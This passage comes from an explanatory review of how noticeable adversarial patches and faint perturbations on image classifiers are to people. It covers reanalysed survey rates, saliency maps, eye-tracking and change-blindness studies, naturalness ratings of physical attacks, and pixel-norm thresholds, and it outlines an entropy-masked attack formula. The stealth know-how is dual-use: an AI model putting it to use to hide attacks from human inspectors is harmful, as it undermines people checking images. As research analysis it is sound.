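Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. If people mark altered and unaltered images equally often, d′ is zero, whether they mark a tenth of them or nearly all.

Neither version of the study calculates d′, but the published rates are enough to estimate it. For the new patch, the estimate is z(0.3696) − z(0.1215) = −0.3329 + 1.1675 = 0.8346.

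| Images | Marked as patched | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 12.15% | |
| Inconspicuous patch (2021) | 36.96% | 0.83 |
| PS-GAN | 89.90% | 2.44 |
| Google Patch | 93.63% | 2.69 |

In the simplest form of the theory, where both curves have the same width, a d′ of 0.83 means someone shown one patched and one natural image would pick the patched one about 72% of the time. The figures for PS-GAN and Google Patch would be 96% and 97%. The new patch is much harder to see than the other two, but people did better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

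The calculation also shows that the 36.96% depends on how cautious the participants were, as well as on the patch. With the same d′, they would have marked about 21% of the new patches if they had been cautious enough to mark only 5% of the natural images, and about 62% if they had been suspicious enough to mark 30%. A paper that reported the 21% without the 5% could make the patch look almost twice as well hidden as it does here.

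These values of d′ come from rates averaged over many people, which can understate individual sensitivity. For example, if two observers both have a d′ of 1, a cautious one might mark 2% of natural images and 15% of patched ones, while a suspicious one might mark 30% and 68%. Their average rates, 16% and 41%, give a d′ of only 0.78. If the survey participants differed a lot in caution, the typical person's sensitivity to the new patch was probably higher than 0.83.

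The usual solution is to calculate d′ for each person and average the results, but this survey was too small for that. If the researchers divided the second half of the images evenly, each set of 20 contained only about three natural images. With an average false-alarm rate of 12%, about two-thirds of participants would have marked none of the three, and d′ is undefined when a rate is zero. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* reports the same problem in an experiment on rhythm and corrects for it by adding half a response to the count. With three images, that correction would turn a false-alarm rate of zero into 17%, which is above the group's average.

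Luo and colleagues give no margins of error. If a third of the images in the second half were natural and every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the new patch's d′ would run from roughly 0.65 to 1.02. The true uncertainty is larger because each participant judged 20 images and about 20 people judged each image, so the judgements were not independent. A few odd-looking natural photographs could have raised the false-alarm rate considerably. Even so, this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between d′ values of 0.83 and 2.44.

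### The ranking

In a further test, 103 people judged how natural the images looked. The researchers showed 30 photographs in four versions each: the original, and one with each of the three patches. Participants gave 4 to the most natural version and 1 to the least natural. The originals averaged 3.548, the new patch 3.078, PS-GAN 1.912 and Google Patch 1.554.

These numbers are average ranks, not ratings of quality. If every participant had used each rank from 1 to 4 once per group, the four averages would add up to 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). They add up to 10.092, which is too far from 10 to be explained by rounding, so some participants may have given tied ranks or left out an answer.

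Because the total is fixed, each score depends on the other images in the group. The new patch scored above 3 partly because it was compared with two patches that most people found ugly. The same patch could have scored close to 1 against three untouched photographs. A score of 3.078 therefore does not mean that people found the image natural, because they might have considered all three patches unnatural and this one the least bad.

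The comparison with the original is more informative, because the original averaged 0.47 higher than the new patch. Participants evidently did see a difference with the versions in front of them. If they had found the two equally natural, and both better than the rest, each would have averaged 3.5. If these two had always taken the top two places, the gap would mean that people preferred the original in about 74% of groups. They did not always do so, which makes this only a rough guide.

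Luo and colleagues point out that the more often people marked a type of image in the survey, the less natural they found it in the ranking. The correlation is about −0.99, but it is based on only four pairs of averages. With so few points, any two tests that put the four types in opposite order, with roughly similar spacing, will give a value near −1. Both sets of data are also human answers, and the researchers never compared either set with the saliency maps, so they did not test whether the patches that looked fainter on the maps were the ones that people missed.

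They could have done so with the images they already had. The survey contained 50 images with the new patch, and each could have had a saliency score and a share of participants who marked it. A scatter plot of these 50 points would have shown whether the maps predict what people notice when the garish patches are excluded. The published average would be the same whether about a third of people spotted each patch or everybody spotted a third of the patches and nobody spotted the others.

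### How far the survey supports the claim

The participants knew that some images contained patches and were looking for them. An unsuspecting person glancing at a photograph would probably notice fewer, so the survey may overstate how often people would notice the new patch in ordinary use. But the obvious patches in each set may have had the opposite effect, because someone who has just seen a Google Patch may expect every patch to look like that and miss one that blends in.

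At least half the images in the survey were altered, or about five-sixths if the second half was evenly divided. An inspector would rarely see such a high proportion. People who see a patch in most images soon learn to expect one, which affects how readily they mark the next image.

Participants also chose their own set of 20 images. If many chose the same set, its images count for more in the averages. The study does not report how many answer sheets each set received, how large the images appeared on screen, or how long people looked at them. It also does not explain how the researchers selected 50 images for the survey when they had 1,000 patches for each photograph. If they picked the ones that looked best, the result describes an attacker who does the same, and the average patch would be easier to see.

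The 2021 paper includes a saliency map for LaVAN but no survey responses to compare it with. Bai, Luo and Zhao say that they removed LaVAN from the survey because its patches, like Google Patch, have no meaningful content, and because they wanted to keep the survey simple. But the 2020 preprint reports identical survey results, and its saliency maps do not include LaVAN. LaVAN was probably never in the survey and was added to the maps later.

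The survey supports the 2021 paper's claim that the new patch "greatly reduces the detection risks" well when the comparison is with PS-GAN and Google Patch. The paper also concedes that natural images did better. Elsewhere, it compares the patch with faint noise spread over a whole image and calls both "nonobservable". That word is wrong for the patch, because people who were looking for patches marked more than a third of the images that had this one, three times the rate for images with none.

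Later work has repeated the claim without the figures. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which introduces a benchmark for testing classifiers against patches, describes the method as generating "difficult-to-detect adversarial patches". The description omits that the difficulty is relative to two conspicuous rivals and that it concerns detection by people rather than software.

### Patches on street signs

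The researchers also printed their patches and stuck them on five street signs. To make the patches, they used photographs of each sign taken from the front, one metre away, and added a term to the training that favoured colours a printer can reproduce. On another day, at about the same time to keep the light similar, they took 195 photographs from several angles and at up to four metres. Luo and colleagues report that 60 of 162 photographs (37%) fooled Inception V3, which produced labels such as "golf cart" and "toilet tissue". They do not explain why the total is 162 rather than 195. They also give no error rate for the same views without a patch, so some of the 60 may have been ordinary mistakes.

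Liu and colleagues did measure this baseline in their own street test, where their classifier recognised a speed-limit sign in 86.7% of photographs without a patch and in 17.2% with one.

Neither team asked anyone whether the patches on the signs were noticeable, and the results of the online survey may not apply to them. The new patch imitates its background as it appeared in one photograph taken from the front. Printing changes the colours a little, and paper can reflect light differently from the metal around it, so the edges may show more on the street than on a screen. But a driver has only a moment to look, and may take a slightly discoloured square for dirt or an old repair.

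## Whether low saliency means that people will not notice

Bai, Luo and Zhao treated a faint saliency map as a sign that people would overlook their patch. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four steps:

1. The map predicts where people look in ordinary images.
2. It still does so after an attacker has changed the image.
3. People notice what they look at and miss what they don't look at.
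4. Therefore, an altered region that does not stand out in the map goes unnoticed.

The argument applies only to changes confined to one region. If faint noise covers the whole image, people look at altered pixels wherever they look, and whether they notice anything depends on how visible the noise is.

### Gaze in ordinary photographs

The best fixation predictors do well on ordinary photographs. Contrast models do not, and the 2021 maps came from a contrast method.

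Even a good saliency map mostly predicts where people look when they have no particular task. Mateescu and Bajić (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision*, divide visual attention into two stages. In the first, objects that differ from their surroundings in features such as colour or orientation pop out within 25 to 50 milliseconds. The second is slower and deliberate, and can override the first. Their example is a lit phone in a dark cinema, which people notice at once but soon decide to ignore. Saliency mainly concerns the first stage. An inspector who searches a photograph corner by corner is relying on the second, and will eventually look at the low-saliency areas too.

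### Images made to shift the prediction

A saliency predictor's score on ordinary photographs may not apply to adversarial images. The best evidence on this comes from *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017), in which Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues wanted to edit photographs so that people would look more, or less, at a chosen object. Tracking people's eyes for every candidate edit would have been impractical, so they used DeepGaze's predictions instead.

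When they adjusted an image's pixels directly, they could make DeepGaze predict any gaze pattern they liked while the image looked unchanged (apparently by their own inspection). These images were adversarial examples for the saliency model. To avoid producing such examples, they trained a single network to edit many photographs, which left less room for tricks that work on only one image. They also penalised edits that changed the content or texture too much.

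They then tested the edits on 23 people, using 24 photographs in three versions each: the original and two edits with opposite aims. Participants looked freely at each of the 72 images for three seconds. For 21 of the photographs, the edits were meant to raise or lower the probability that people would look at particular objects. The table gives the average change in that probability.

| Aim of the edit | Change DeepGaze predicted | Change measured |
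|---|---|---|
| More gaze on the object | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| Less gaze on the object | −0.15 | −0.04 |

The edits worked in the intended direction on average, but the actual effects were only about a fifth and a quarter as large as predicted. Memory probably didn't weaken the effects, even though participants saw every photograph three times, because the changes were much the same (+0.08 and −0.03) when the researchers counted only the first version each participant saw.

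For some images, DeepGaze even got the direction of the change wrong. It predicted that the probability of people looking at a man in one image would fall by 0.32, and at a girl in another by 0.10, but both probabilities rose by 0.07. Gatys and colleagues found that the errors were most obvious where the meaning of the scene guides people's eyes. People keep looking at a face in the middle of a picture after an edit has lowered its predicted saliency. They could therefore look often at a patch on a face even if the patch has a low value on the saliency map.

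These images were designed to change DeepGaze's output, whereas most adversarial patches are designed to fool a classifier, so DeepGaze may do better on patches. But this version of DeepGaze takes its features from VGG-19, a network trained to classify objects, and a patch that misleads one classifier often misleads others. Such a patch could therefore disturb the gaze prediction too, and finding out in which direction would require recording people's gaze. Newer predictors may be harder to fool. Still, Gatys and colleagues' explanation, that the model relies on different information in the image than people do, would apply to any imperfect predictor.

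A low saliency value is least reliable as a sign that people will not notice a patch if the attacker trained the patch to get a low value. Getting a low value is even easier on a contrast map that ignores colour, because the patch only has to match the brightness of its surroundings.

### Looking at something and missing it

Even if a map predicts gaze correctly, whether people notice a patch depends on how closely noticing follows looking. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000), in *Picture Changes During Blinks*, recorded the eye movements of ten people who were searching 48 colour photographs for changes. Part of each photograph changed whenever the viewer blinked, and changed back at the next blink. The changes were large. On average, they covered 4% to 5% of the picture, more than twice the share that the 2021 patch covers, and altered the brightness of the changed area by about half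 of the full range.

Viewers who were looking within one degree of the change when it happened still missed it more than 40% of the time. This figure does not transfer directly to adversarial images, because the viewers had to compare the picture with their memory of it from before the blink. Someone inspecting a single image is looking for something odd that is still there.

People can also miss things that stay in view. *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* describes an experiment in which images appeared at virtual bus stops while participants attended to something else. In trials where participants gave the images the lowest visibility rating, they had still gazed at them for an average of 1.37 seconds. The average was almost the same in two exploratory experiments.

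In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, drivers in a simulator failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 16 occasions. Eye tracking showed that they had looked at it on 11 of these. They had not looked at it for measurably less time than at the motorcycles they did report, although 11 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. As the title suggests, some drivers may have seen the motorcycle and forgotten it before reporting it. A study of adversarial images can reduce this problem by leaving the image on the screen until the participant answers.

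What people miss also depends on their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which participants looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. One photograph contained something unexpected. Ten percent of participants did not report a child running towards the road, while more than half did not report an adult or child standing close to it. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, noticing one abnormality in a scan can make radiologists less likely to notice others. An inspector who has found a harmless smudge might likewise overlook a patch elsewhere in the picture.

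A bright spot on the patch in a gaze map does not prove that people noticed the patch. *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays* reports that a change can draw people's gaze even when they fail to identify it. Mateescu and Bajić describe a related experiment in which one of three grey discs appeared 16 milliseconds before the others. Participants could not accurately say which disc had appeared first, yet they responded 11 milliseconds faster to a dot that then appeared inside that disc.

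### Noticing something without looking at it

Noticing without looking is the bigger problem for an attack paper, because a low value on the map is supposed to mean that people will look elsewhere and so miss the patch. In the experiment with blinks, viewers whose eyes were between two and ten degrees from a change detected it on about 10% of blinks, and a viewer who keeps looking gets more chances. The estimate is less certain at the larger distances, where O'Regan and colleagues had only about ten detections for each type of change.

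In *Visual Attention and Change Detection*, Boyer, Smith and colleagues (2011) also counted how often people found changes without looking at them. Participants saw two versions of a photograph alternate, with a blank grey screen between them. In one experiment, 20 participants had a limited viewing time and then clicked where they thought the change had been.

| | Located the change | Did not locate it |
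|---|---|---|
| Looked at it | 48.1% | 11.5% |
| Did not look at it | 12.1% | 28.3% |

Participants missed 19% of the changes they had looked at and located 30% of the changes they had not looked at. Random clicking would have located only about 3%, the average share of the picture that the changed areas covered. The 30% may understate how often people notice a change without looking directly at it. Some participants probably noticed a change from the corner of an eye and then looked at it to make sure, so they appear in the table among those who looked.

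These figures make it possible to estimate how much an attacker gains by keeping people's eyes off a patch. Let g be the probability that someone looks at the patch, a the probability that they notice it if they look, and b the probability that they notice it if they don't. Then

P(notice) = g·a + (1 − g)·b.

In this experiment, g was 0.60, a was 0.81 and b was 0.30, which gives 0.60. If only 20% of people had looked, the result would have been 0.40, and if nobody had, 0.30.

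The calculation treats a and b as fixed, but they depend on the alteration. A patch that closely matches its background would lower both, so it would be harder to notice even for someone looking straight at it. A fixation predictor estimates only g. A contrast map comes closer to measuring how well the patch blends in, but only for the features it includes, which may be just brightness.

### Computed saliency and detection

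Boyer and colleagues also tested directly whether saliency predicts detection. They used the model of Itti and colleagues to pick one region of high saliency and one of low saliency in each of 28 outdoor photographs, then recoloured or removed the feature there. In their first experiment, 35 people searched for the changes with a generous time limit. On average, they first looked at the highly salient changes after 4.3 seconds and at the low-saliency ones after 5.9 seconds. They also reported the highly salient changes sooner. After allowing for the size of the changed area, the correlation between saliency and response time was −0.34, so saliency accounted for about 12% of the variation.

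In the experiment with limited viewing time, participants found 66% of the changes in highly salient regions and 54% of those in low-saliency regions, so low saliency made changes only somewhat harder to find. Participants knew that something was changing, and unsuspecting viewers would presumably find fewer changes in both kinds of region.

Other researchers did not find even this modest effect. Boyer and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Wright (2005) and by Stirk and Underwood (2007), in which computed saliency did not predict how quickly people detected changes. Meaning did matter in those studies, such as whether the changed object suited the scene.

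The experiment with blinks supports the same conclusion. O'Regan and colleagues asked five judges to describe each photograph, then changed either something that at least three judges had mentioned or something that none had. The two sets of changes were closely matched in size, colour difference and brightness difference. When the judges had mentioned the changed item, viewers most often spotted the change at the first blink, but when no judge had mentioned it, they most often had still not found the change after 15 blinks or 48 seconds. A contrast map would have little basis for distinguishing the two sets. An adversarial patch may therefore be harder to notice than the map suggests if it is on an unimportant part of a scene, and easier to notice if it is on the main subject.

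### Gaze and naturalness in simulated driving

The changes in these psychology experiments were not made to fool a model. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded both gaze and human judgements for adversarial images, in a collection called Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN).

They began by surveying 48 papers on attacks that use physical objects, such as painted cars or printed patterns. Of these, 20 emphasised that their attack looked natural or was stealthy. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support this, and only five tested it with people, using very different methods.

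For their own study, Li and colleagues made images of cars in the CARLA driving simulator. The cars came in seven versions, five with patterns from published attacks, one with an ordinary paint design, and one with nothing unusual. The researchers rendered each version against two backgrounds, in two levels of light, at three distances, and from eight vertical and four horizontal angles, for a total of 384 images per version and 2,688 in all.

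The participants were 126 people recruited on a campus, with an average age of 22. They saw one image at a time on a 16-inch screen, without the unaltered version for comparison. An eye tracker recorded their gaze for 2.5 seconds, and they then rated how natural the image was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, and each image received about 15 ratings on average. After quality checks, every image still had ratings and gaze records from at least ten people.

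The clean cars averaged 3.93 out of 5. MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, averaged 2.77. The other four attacks scored lower, including two whose developers had claimed that they looked more natural than earlier attacks. The 1.16-point gap between the clean cars and MeshAdv is a better measure of the attack's effect than MeshAdv's distance from 5, because the clean cars also scored below 5. The simulator's artificial look may partly explain why they did.

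Viewing conditions had a large effect on how natural the cars looked. Cars looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light and from certain angles, and changing the conditions alone raised naturalness by up to 34.73%. The image used in the attack mattered less. Three of the attacks build their patterns around an ordinary image, in this study a bird, the cartoon character Pikachu and a smile. Replacing each of these with a cat, the most natural of the ten images tried, raised their ratings by 8.09%, 6.01% and 5.04%. Even a rating of 2.77 would rise only to 2.99 with an 8% gain.

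Conditions also changed which attack looked more natural. UPC, the attack with the bird, looked more natural than AdvCam, the one with Pikachu, across the whole collection, but AdvCam looked more natural at ten metres and from some angles. A paper that tests two attacks under one set of conditions could therefore report either as more natural. Li and colleagues recommend testing under several sets of conditions.

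### What the gaze records add

People gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated (p < 0.05) and when more of it fell on the vehicle (p < 0.001). These results fit the idea that odd-looking patterns draw the eye. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make patterns look more natural by steering gaze away from the vehicle.

But the correlation could arise in other ways. A car that is farther away takes up less of the image, so less gaze lands on it, and its pattern is harder to make out. Distance did affect the ratings, and the one-way tests that Li and colleagues report for gaze do not separate the effect of gaze from that of distance. The instructions may also have contributed, because people who have to rate an image's naturalness will examine whatever looks suspicious. Their gaze may therefore be concentrated because they have already noticed the pattern.

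One of the five attacks, DAS (dual attention suppression), allows a more direct test because it was designed to evade human attention. If it did, people should have looked at its cars differently from those of the other attacks. Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze pattern (p = 0.967 on average). A high p-value does not prove that the patterns were identical, but there were 384 images per attack, and the result gives no sign that the design worked. The participants had been asked to judge the image, and the car was the obvious thing to look at, so DAS might still divert the gaze of a passer-by who has no reason to study the car.

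The study measured naturalness, so a low rating does not establish that a participant recognised the pattern as an attack. It also compared the ratings with recorded gaze rather than with the output of a fixation predictor, which would add its own errors to the already weak relationship between gaze and ratings.

### A program trained to imitate the ratings

Collecting ratings from people is slow and costs money, so Li and colleagues also trained a program to estimate the ratings from the image alone. The program provides another way to study how much people's gaze reveals about their judgements.

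The program starts from ResNet50, a standard image network, and adds two kinds of training. The first uses the spread of human ratings as well as their average. For each image, the program estimates a probability p₁ to p₅ for each of the five ratings, and the training pushes these towards the proportions of participants who gave each rating. The predicted score is the average that the probabilities imply:

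ŷ = Σₗ pₗ·l, for l = 1 to 5.

The second kind uses gaze. The researchers use a version of Grad-CAM to compute an explanation map, A, of the program's estimate. They add ‖A − S‖², the squared difference between this map and the gaze map, S, to the training loss. This trains the program to base its rating on the parts of the image that people looked at.

Li and colleagues scored the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if the program puts the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also measured how similar the explanation maps were to the gaze maps, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

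| Training | Rank correlation with ratings | Similarity to gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 0.692 | 0.207 |
| With gaze | 0.712 | 0.611 |
| With the spread of ratings | 0.715 | 0.238 |
| With both | 0.750 | 0.718 |

Gaze training tripled the similarity to gaze but raised the correlation with the ratings by only 0.02. The gain was slightly larger, about 0.035, for a program that had already learned from the spread of ratings. So a program can learn fairly well where people look but become only a little better at predicting how natural they will find the image. This may be partly because the basic network had already learned most of the useful information in gaze data by other means.

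The researchers then collected ratings and gaze data in the same way for 504 photographs of real scenes. Without further training, the full program's correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.750 to 0.428. This was still higher than the 0.395 reached by the best of the 13 other methods they tried, but it is too low for the program to replace a study with people.

Two widely used measures of image similarity did worse on the simulated images. SSIM, which compares small areas of two images by brightness, contrast and structure, had a rank correlation of 0.457 with the ratings. LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from the two images, had a correlation of only 0.106. Li and colleagues advise against using either as an indicator of naturalness for physical attacks. They suggest that LPIPS and similar methods fail because adversarial patterns distort the network features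 these methods depend on. If so, a fixation predictor built on a classifier could fail for the same reason.

### What a saliency map is still good for

A program can compute a saliency map in a fraction of a second and gives the same map every time, whereas people's answers depend on how cautious they are and what they saw just before. The 2021 study produced far more patches than any survey could cover. A saliency program could check all of them and pick out the glaring ones, leaving the researchers to test a sample of the rest on people. The maps in that study picked out the two older patches that participants usually noticed.

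If a patch stands out on the saliency map and the same place in the original image does not, this is reasonable evidence that the attack has made the region more conspicuous. A paper that claims its patch is hard to see then has to explain the result. People might still notice the patch without becoming suspicious, as the graffiti-like stickers on the stop sign illustrate. Some viewers might not see it at all, since people sometimes look straight at an object and miss it.

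A low saliency value supports much less than a high one, whichever kind of map it comes from. It is stronger evidence if the attacker did not use the map to design the patch, if the value is low across all the images and not just a few examples, and if an ordinary sticker in the same place scores higher. But people in the experiment by Boyer and colleagues located 54% of the changes in regions of low saliency, so even then, a claim that people will not notice a patch needs a test in which people look for it.

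## How large a change must be before people see it

People miss a small enough change even when they look straight at it. Papers on faint, whole-image attacks therefore usually limit the size of the change instead of predicting where people look. The limit only helps if changes below it are hard to see, which depends on how the paper measures size.

### The just noticeable difference

*Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) describes the just noticeable difference (JND) both as the smallest change that people see and as the largest distortion that they still miss under a given viewing condition. The definition includes the viewing condition because a faint pattern may be visible on a large, bright monitor but not on a phone. The same person may also see a borderline change once and miss it the next time, so researchers usually report a median or other summary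 of many answers.

A classical approximation, the generalised Weber's law, says that the threshold grows with the signal:

JND(X) = kX + ΔXₛ.

X is the strength of the signal, such as the brightness of a surface, and k is a constant for that type of stimulus. ΔXₛ is a small amount that keeps the threshold above zero when the signal is very weak. With the invented values k = 0.02 and ΔXₛ = 1, the threshold is 2 for a signal of 50 and 5 for a signal of 200. People would therefore see a change of 4 in the dim area and miss it in the bright one, so no single cap on the size of a change would suit both areas.

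### Pixel norms

A computer stores a colour image as a long list of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A pixel norm turns the differences between two such lists into one number. For a change δ, the p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The larger p is, the more the Lp norm depends on the largest individual changes. Attack papers mostly use the three norms in the table, which also shows the size of two example changes under each.

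| Norm | What it measures | One value changed by 100 | 10,000 values changed by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values changed | 1 | 10,000 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 100 | 100 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | 100 | 1 |

Changing one value in an image by 100 might produce a tiny coloured dot, while hardly anyone would see 10,000 values change by 1 each. Both changes have the same L2 norm, but the L0 norm of the fainter one is 10,000 times as large.

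L∞ is the usual choice for faint noise, and its cap is the ε of earlier sections. A cap of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale equals 8/255 in papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), the researchers who introduced this norm reasoned that digital devices round off very small changes, an argument that doesn't address human eyesight. The paper calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, and points out that the number of changed pixels also matters for human perception.

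Most later papers also used pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 did. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

### Close by the norm, different to people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The earlier example of a picture shifted by one pixel illustrates why it is not necessary. In the paper's two examples, both thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, slight rotations or shifts changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values.

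To show that a small norm is not sufficient, researchers asked 399 people online to name what they saw in small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images from an ordinary attack on a classifier, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered about as little, by the norm, to mislead both people and the classifier. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

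| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (about 25 out of 255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 row concerns handwritten digits, which a member of the team edited by hand in a photo editor. Changing a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another. The attack by Papernot and colleagues, which Sharif and colleagues used for the middle column, makes a change of about the same size by L0, but it leaves specks through which people can still read the original digit.

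These results show that the norms do not guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. But the experiment, like the study by Papernot and colleagues, tested whether people could name what they saw, not whether they noticed a change. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that naming is a proxy, and that testing whether an attack is inconspicuous would require asking people a different question.

### One threshold for every image

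Sen and colleagues argued that people can notice a change in a normal-sized photograph well before they misname the object. They therefore measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change people can detect.

They tested the assumption behind capping a pixel norm, which is that there is some norm p for which every image has a threshold r. A typical observer sees no difference if the altured image is closer to the original than r, and sees one if the distance is r or more. Under this hypothesis, the threshold may vary between images, but for any one image only the distance matters, not which pixels changed.

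The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels wide. Each photograph had ten "directions", which are fixed patterns of change that can be made stronger or weaker. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, and submitted the image once it looked just noticeably different from the original.

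Eight of the ten directions changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The sets ranged from one red value to all 268,203 values in the image. The changed values formed scattered dots, a box in the centre or an area around the animal's eyes. The other two directions were noise patterns from standard attacks on Inception V3. In the first eight directions, people could give up if they still saw nothing at a strength of 128. When only one value changed, they gave up about half the time.

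The researchers used four extra trials to check whether participants were paying attention. In these, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and the researchers kept only the 42 of 68 participants who submitted between steps 18 and 22 all four times.

### The cat's eyes

The most important comparison is between two changes to the cat photograph, each of which altered 288 red values. Participants noticed the change at a median strength of 62 when the altered values were scattered over the photograph, and at 37 when they were around the eyes.

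If s values each change by an amount a, the p-norm of the change is

(s·aᵖ)^(1/p) = a·s^(1/p).

Both changes have s = 288, so the factor s^(1/p) is the same for both at every p, and for L∞ the formula reduces to a. If the hypothesis were true for any of these norms, people would therefore have noticed the two changes at the same strength. The difference between 62 and 37 rules out the hypothesis for all of them, whatever the threshold r is. If only strength mattered, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in 100,000.

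L0 also fails, because it equals 288 at every strength above zero. If it predicted what people notice, they would see the change at the first step or never.

It is less clear why people noticed the change around the eyes sooner. Sen and colleagues had expected this because people pay attention to eyes. But the altered values there were also close together, and a cluster may be easier to see than the same number of separate dots. Under either explanation, the comparison shows that the norms don't reliably measure how noticeable a change is, but it is weak evidence that attention was the cause.

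Other comparisons also contradicted the norms. On the panda image, participants noticed scattered changes to 288 red values at a median strength of 57.5, but when the 288 values were all three colours of 96 pixels, the median was 31. They also noticed a change to a large central box at a median strength of 6, but a change to the entire picture only at 9.5. Under every norm with p above zero, changing more values should never make the change harder to see. The researchers suspect the box's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

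*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compares the smallest changes people notice with the common L∞ cap of 8. On the panda image, people noticed one standard attack's noise when the largest change was only 4, so the cap permits visible attacks. On the cat image, they did not notice a change to a small box of 96 pixels until it reached 35, but Inception V3 was already labelling the cat "lynx" at 20. A defence designed only for changes of up to 8 would miss this attack, and many people would not notice it either. The two thresholds differ by a factor of almost nine, so no single cap can both exclude the visible noise and cover the unnoticed box.

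### Other ways to measure the change

Even if no norm is right, one may still be a useful approximation. For each measure, the original study calculated the distance at which people noticed a change, then ranked the measures by how much that distance varied between directions and participants. It varied least under the norm with p = 3.

The cat image shows why an intermediate value of p might do better. People noticed a small box, with 288 changed values, at a strength of 35 and a larger box, with 30,603 changed values, at 12. Measured by L∞, which ignores the number of changed values, the small box had to reach 2.9 times the distance of the large one before people noticed it. Measured by L2, the large box had to reach 3.5 times the distance of the small one. With p = 3, that ratio falls to 1.6.

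For the 2020 version, Sen and colleagues used a stricter score. They found the median distance at which people noticed a change in each of the ten directions, leaving out trials in which people gave up, and divided the largest median by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| p = 3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
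| Deep-network distance | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| Structural similarity (1 − SSIM) | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

L∞ did better than p = 3 on the panda. Even the best score in the table, 11.2, means that a change in one direction had to cover about eleven times the distance of a change in another before people saw it.

Structural similarity (SSIM) did badly even though it is meant to reflect how people judge image quality. This is probably partly because it is averaged over the whole image, so a change to one value hardly affects it, although some participants saw the change. Sharif and colleagues had already found that SSIM can be wrong about much larger differences. Photographs of two different animals had a similarity of 0.89 out of 1, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77.

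The deep-network distance compares the features that Inception V3 extracts from two images. On the macaw image, people noticed the scattered red dots at a median distance of 1.8 and one of the attacks at 13.6. The difference makes sense because the researchers had computed the attack to disturb Inception V3, so the extracted features changed a lot before people saw anything.

These measures fail on more than the three animal photographs. In their PAN driving study, Li and colleagues also found that SSIM and LPIPS were poor guides to human ratings. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues ran 20 attacks on six image collections and found that most made changes people could see. They concluded that some quality measures can help attackers design less visible changes, but that a significant gap remains between these measures and human judgement.

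### How far the thresholds apply

Participants in the arrow-key experiment saw the original at the start of each trial and could return to it at any time. People inspecting an image usually have no original to compare it with, so the measured thresholds are probably too low for ordinary inspection. They are best suited to testing the claim that people cannot tell an altered image from the original.

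The thresholds also depend on how sure participants wanted to be before they submitted an image. A cautious person would press the key a few more times, and the study did not separate this caution from eyesight, which a measure such as d′ would do. Caution matters less when comparing the dots with the eyes, because the same 42 people did both. But everyone did the trials in the same order, so practice may have lowered some thresholds more than others. It would be surprising if practice explained a gap as large as the one between 62 and 37.

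### Busy texture

A faint pattern is harder to see on gravel than on clear sky. Vision scientists call this masking, because the existing detail hides the added detail. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses this effect, though the paper does not use the term.

They started with a standard attack that moves every pixel a small step towards the wrong answer and repeats until the network is confident of it. Their version multiplies each step by a local strength:

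x ← x − ε · E · sign(∇J).

Here ε is the size of a step, J measures how far the network's output is from the answer the attacker wants, and sign(∇J) gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase J. The map E gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the attack does not change pixels where E is zero.

The researchers derived E from the local entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels around a pixel are:

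S = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of nearby pixels at each grey level and the sum runs over all levels. In a patch of sky with only one grey level, S is 0. If 16 levels are equally common and the logarithm has base 2, S is 4. For their user study, the researchers attacked only pixels with an entropy above 4.2. The calculation ignores colour, so it would treat a red and green pattern of even brightness as plain.

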